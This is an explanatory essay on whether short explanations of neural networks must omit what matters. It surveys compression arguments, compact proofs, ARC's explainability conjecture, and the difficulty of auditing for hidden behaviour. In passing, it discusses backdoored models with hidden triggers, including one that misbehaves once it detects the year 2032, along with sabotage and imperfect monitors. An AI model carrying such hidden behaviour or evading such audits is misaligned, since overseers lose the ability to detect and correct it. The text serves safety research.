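Much of what lies outside the word directions can still be described. The warm-start summaries mention things like an unclosed bracket or a formal tone, which affect the next word but aren't words the model is about to produce. Other information may be harder to express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that may be unable to state the hidden trigger for its bad behaviour, even though other methods can detect the trigger. Their descriptions also cover one activation at a time and don't show how a model arranges or combines its representations. The word "Tuesday"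 in a description, or as a label in a dictionary of features, would not reveal that a model arranges the weekdays in a circle.

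## Must an explanation shorter than the network lose something that matters?

A natural language autoencoder needs several paragraphs to describe one activation, and it still leaves things out. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could explain a whole language model in a form short enough to understand. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they criticise mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does by finding the neurons and circuits responsible. Their central argument has four steps:

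1. An advanced model's abilities depend on terabytes of weights, and nobody is likely to compress these into something tiny without losing much of what the model can do.
2. A person can only work with a short explanation, ideally one that fits in short-term memory. A paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte.
3. Such an explanation omits almost everything, since a terabyte is a billion kilobytes.
4. What it omits affects how the model behaves, especially in unusual cases that no simple rule covers.

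They support the first step by saying that if a paragraph could capture the model, engineers could probably have built a far smaller one. They support the last step by saying that the risks often lie in unusual cases. They quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who wrote that people looking for explanations tend to search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions.

They also cite a series of disappointments. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, but in 2020 researchers found that setting layers of the network to random values barely changed some of these maps. In 2021 other researchers found that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT shared a clear pattern in one dataset but not in another. A team at DeepMind worked for months to find a group of neurons involved in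 one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. When the team slightly changed the task's format, those neurons explained less of the model's performance. Their last example is DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders.

These cases show that researchers have often trusted explanations too soon. They are weaker evidence that a short explanation must lose something that matters. A saliency map that looks the same for a random network never depended on what the trained network had learned, so compression did not cause its failure. The BERT neuron's label failed because it came from too narrow a set of sentences. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent", but researchers have since used descriptions of activations to trace Claude's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training data.

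### How far a network can be compressed

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a mathematical version of the argument. He measures the complexity of a function f by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Suppose an explanation g is simpler than the network f, so K(g) < K(f). Then g must differ from f on at least one input, because two functions that agree on every input are the same function and have the same complexity. This result makes Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong more precise. It does not apply when a program as short as the explanation can compute the network's function exactly.

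The theorem does not show which networks those are. The size of the weight file sets an upper limit on a network's complexity, but the true figure could be much lower, and there is no general way to compute it. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of AlphaZero, which had no training data. A program containing the rules of the games, the learning procedure and a random seed could in principle reproduce all its weights. If compressing a network means finding the shortest program for it, then AlphaZero is highly compressible, and the first step of the argument is false for it. (A similar program for a language model would also have to contain the training text.)

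But a chess player could not learn why AlphaZero moves its bishop to g5 by reading this program. Somebody would have to repeat the training and then study the result. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) similarly points out that a compressed zip file is not generally easier to understand than the original. Conversely, no program much shorter than a million random digits can reproduce them, but "a million random digits" may be all anyone needs to know about them, unless they are the key to a code.

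Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the task. In simplified form, their inequality is

E[C(Y|X)] ≤ E[−log₂ Q(Y|X)] + L + small terms

Here X is a question, Y is the right answer, and C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X. Q(Y|X) is the probability the AI system assigns to Y, and L is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of the system. Someone with this explanation can calculate Q, and then needs about −log₂ Q more bits to pick out Y. Together, the explanation and these bits specify Y, so their combined length can't be much less than C(Y|X). If the answers are complex and the system predicts them well, the explanation must be long.

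Suzuki and Wang conclude that good performance in a complex environment rules out an explanation that is both understandable and completely faithful. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts that matter for a given application.

Their inequality is weaker than this conclusion suggests. An answer can be specified by writing it out in full, so C(Y|X) can't be much greater than the answer's length. If a model's answers are a page long on average, a one-page explanation satisfies the inequality, however large the model is. A faithful explanation of such a model would probably need to be far longer, but this theorem doesn't prove that.

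Hendrycks and Hiscott mention that models often keep most of their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a reason to study how the whole model is organised instead of studying its parts. But it is also evidence that much of a model's detail makes little difference to its overall behaviour, which weakens the first step of their argument.

The second step is true of anything a person has to keep in mind all at once. But people use encyclopaedias and maps without memorising them, and a dictionary with millions of features can be useful to someone who looks up only twenty of them. Rao shows that an explanation restricted to a small region of inputs can be much simpler than one for the whole function, though the reader then depends on the region being the right one.

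### Lost by which measure?

An explanation can recover most of the variance and miss what decides the answer, as the example of two concepts on two units showed. It can also recover little of the variance and still capture what decides the answer. Suppose that a layer holds two independent numbers, a and b, which follow bell curves centred on zero with variances of 99 and 1, and that the network's output is the sign of b. An explanation that keeps only b explains 1 per cent of the variance and predicts every output, while one that keeps only a explains 99 per cent and predicts the output no better than a coin toss.

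| The output is the sign of | Correct predictions from a alone | Correct predictions from b alone |
|---|---|---|
| a | 100% | 50% |
| b | 50% | 100% |
| a + b | 97% | 53% |

In the last row, b matters only when a is close to zero, so ignoring b causes errors in about 3 per cent of cases, all of them borderline. If somebody cares mainly about those cases, the 97 per cent figure makes this explanation look better than it is.

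Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. When the output is the sign of b, the explanation that keeps only b reproduces the outputs perfectly. It leaves out nothing that affects the output, but it matches the activations very poorly when the match is measured by the share of variance explained. Explanatory faithfulness is stricter, but it too requires a choice of what counts as a close match.

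They accept this, and quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". At Nora Belrose's suggestion, they add that one must also choose a measure of precision. Gauderis and colleagues, who want the shortest explanation within a chosen error, also let the analyst choose which errors count, for example only those on ordinary inputs or also those on deliberately changed activations. This is reasonable as long as the analyst chooses the measure before seeing the explanation, since almost any explanation looks good by some measure.

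### What a shorter proof can guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured what happens as an argument about a network gets shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has 8,320 learned numbers. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the networks got 99.92 per cent of them right on average. "It outputs the largest of the four" is therefore a one-sentence description of their behaviour that is wrong on only about 13,000 inputs. (It is also true, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect, that nobody needs a network for this task.)

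The researchers examined the weights and found that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Adding one to a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the order of the four numbers hardly matters.

They then used this knowledge to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a given network. Wherever a program skips a detail, it has to assume the worst value for that detail. They measured the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations.

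| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group smaller numbers and bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the "mean+diff trick" | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because, in this architecture, a network that is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers must also be right on the original input. This proof is about four million times shorter than one that runs the network on every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

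The last two proofs are about equally long, but one uses more knowledge of the network's structure. For example, suppose one part of a network contributes y to a score, where y is either 0 or 10, and another contributes −y plus something between −1 and 1. The total is never below −1. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, which gives a lower bound of −11. If we know that the second part depends mainly on y, we can move the −y into the first part, where it cancels, and the lower bound becomes −1. The mean+diff trick does something similar, and here it doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

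In several groups of proofs that used the simplified account of attention, networks that fitted the account better also tended to get stronger guarantees, even when the proofs were equally long. So shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but a more accurate understanding recovered part of the loss. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method as a general test of how accurate and simple a mechanistic explanation is, and cites further work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

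An explanation can give a weaker guarantee even when the details it omits are unimportant. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent accuracy allows about 790,000 wrong answers, but the networks gave about 13,000. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of the numbers' order on attention, average accuracy barely changed. The explanation could therefore leave out the order, but proving that an omission is harmless takes additional work.

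Small errors made this especially difficult. If a proof simplifies several matrices and each simplification is slightly off, the proof has to allow for the possibility that all the errors add up. In practice they mostly didn't add up, but because the proofs had to allow for it, some could guarantee an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't add up. If so, a short explanation of a network can be true even when there is no short argument that it is safe to rely on.

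Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, hope to solve this with methods from physics. Physicists can describe a material's large-scale behaviour without tracking each atom when the details they ignore have less influence on averages over larger regions. Greenspan and colleagues want methods that discard details of a network only if they also put an upper limit on the effect those details could have. So far this is a research agenda, and they do not claim that networks strictly meet the conditions physicists rely on.

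### Explanations that no human has to read

The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to prevent catastrophic failures of AI systems, drops the requirement that people understand the explanation. Its 2025 conjecture, in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

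The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into another 3n bits in such a way that no two inputs give the same output. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If a circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of them would have a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

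For n = 10, this probability is less than one in 10^444. But a circuit that flips every bit has this property because it turns every input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. Anyone who sees this reason doesn't need to check the million or so inputs.

According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has a short explanation that a single fast program can check. The program accepts each of these circuits when given the right explanation, but it rejects 99 per cent of random circuits whatever text it is given. The organisation thinks a trained network is similar to a circuit with the property, because its low error on the training data would be astonishing in a network with random weights. The organisation says it may lose confidence that networks are explainable in this sense if the conjecture is false.

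The conjecture would not refute Hendrycks and Hiscott, because "short" means something different here. The text's length may grow as any fixed power of the circuit's size, so the text can be longer than the circuit. It is short only compared with a list of all the inputs to check. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* accepts that an explanation of a neural network might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the target for a network with a trillion weights as a single explanation of roughly a trillion numbers, which another program, not a person, would use to answer questions about the network.

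The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that such a program now estimates the average output of certain networks with random weights more efficiently than running them on random inputs. It also says that the organisation does not fully understand any non-trivial case where the explanation must capture learned structure, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign. Learned structure is harder to explain, and more relevant because people want explanations of trained networks.

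An explanation may also be hard to find, even if it is short. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm can extract anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs show. A network whose weights were scrambled in this way might have a simple explanation that nobody could find in the finished weights. The organisation therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training.

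### Explaining for a purpose

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend trying to understand models from the top down, as meteorologists forecast the weather without following each molecule. Their preferred method, representation engineering, involves looking for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to characteristics such as honesty, and then strengthening or weakening those patterns. But such a pattern also leaves out nearly everything else in the network. If leaving out unusual cases rules out a circuit as an explanation, it should rule out a pattern for honesty too. The compression argument counts against all short explanations that claim to be complete, so the case for working from the top down has to rest on which methods have worked better.

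In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) also reject the complaint that explaining mechanisms means reducing everything to its smallest parts. Biologists study mechanisms in ecosystems, organs and cells. They can treat a nerve cell's firing as one step in a larger process or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane, and neither account is more mechanistic than the other. Williams and colleagues therefore doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, and would judge a proposed division by how well it helps people understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

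On this view, an explanation answers a particular question, such as why Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Austin" and not "Sacramento" when the prompt mentions Dallas. The answer should include the features for Dallas and Texas and leave out whatever Haiku uses to write French poetry. An explanation with that omission can't replace Haiku, but it can still answer the question.

Scientific models also leave things out, and the best ones come with an estimate of the error. The school formula for the period of a pendulum ignores how far the pendulum swings. The result is off by about 0.2 per cent for a swing of 10 degrees to each side and about 7 per cent for 60 degrees, so a clockmaker can tell when the omission matters. Few explanations of neural networks come with a similar estimate. A label such as "errors in code" is usually given with no indication of which inputs it holds for.

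Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the right level of detail depends on the purpose. But they also hold that a trained network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, and that other explanations are faithful to the extent that they match it. Williams and colleagues deny that any single division is privileged. Méloux and colleagues found more than 45,000 explanations for a tiny XOR network, which supports Williams and colleagues' view, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the tests in that study were too weak to pick out the right one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that their programme depends on an unproven conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when the networks generalise.

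### Correcting one error or ruling out every hidden behaviour

An explanation can leave out a great deal and still serve some purposes. To correct a single error, an engineer has to find one cause and change it. The descriptions that helped explain Claude's Russian replies left out part of each activation and included some false claims. This did little harm, because the researchers could read the suspect training examples themselves. An engineer can also test a repair on the inputs that used to fail and on a sample of others. If the explanation was wrong, the repair will probably not work, and the engineer can try again.

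Steering and monitoring are somewhat more demanding, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a fairly rough explanation may be enough for both. A monitor that recognises most attempts to write harmful code is still useful if its users know roughly how many it misses. They can estimate this from a measured error rate, as long as future inputs resemble the ones in the test.

Ruling out hidden behaviour is different because the claim covers everything the explanation omits. An auditor who claims that nothing in a network will ever cause sabotage must be right about every component, including the unlabelled ones, whereas an engineer who traces an error to one component only needs to be right about that component. Rao separates an explanation's average error from its worst error on any input. Average error is the wrong measure for ruling out sabotage, because an explanation that fails on one input in a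 billion has a tiny average error even if that failure is sabotage.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. An explanation could match every output before then and omit only the change in behaviour, which is the part that matters. Testing is similarly limited, because N random tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/N, and only for inputs like those tested. Hilton expects methods that examine a model's internals to be more promising than sampling for such rare failures.

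*Competing with sampling* shows how much it could help to know a network's internals. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^(−18). Finding one by random testing would take about 10^18 tests, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

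The same example shows that an explanation can be almost entirely correct and still get its main conclusion badly wrong because of one omission. Suppose that in one of every thousand cases where the first condition holds, the other two also hold, and the explanation omits this weak connection. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 10^(−9), a billion times the estimate. Three million random tests would probably include only about three cases where the first condition holds, far too few to reveal the connection.

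Even a complete explanation of a network would leave out the system around it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a product may let a language model use tools, run it in a loop or combine it with other models. Dangerous behaviour could depend on how these parts interact.

A partial explanation can rule out a particular behaviour if it comes with a limit on the effect of everything it omits. Suppose the part of a network we understand always scores a forbidden action at least 5 points below some permitted one, and everything else can change the difference by at most 2. If the network always takes the action with the highest score, it will never take the forbidden one. But if we can only show that everything else changes the difference by at most 50 points, the same explanation can't rule out the forbidden action, even if the actual change is always close to zero.
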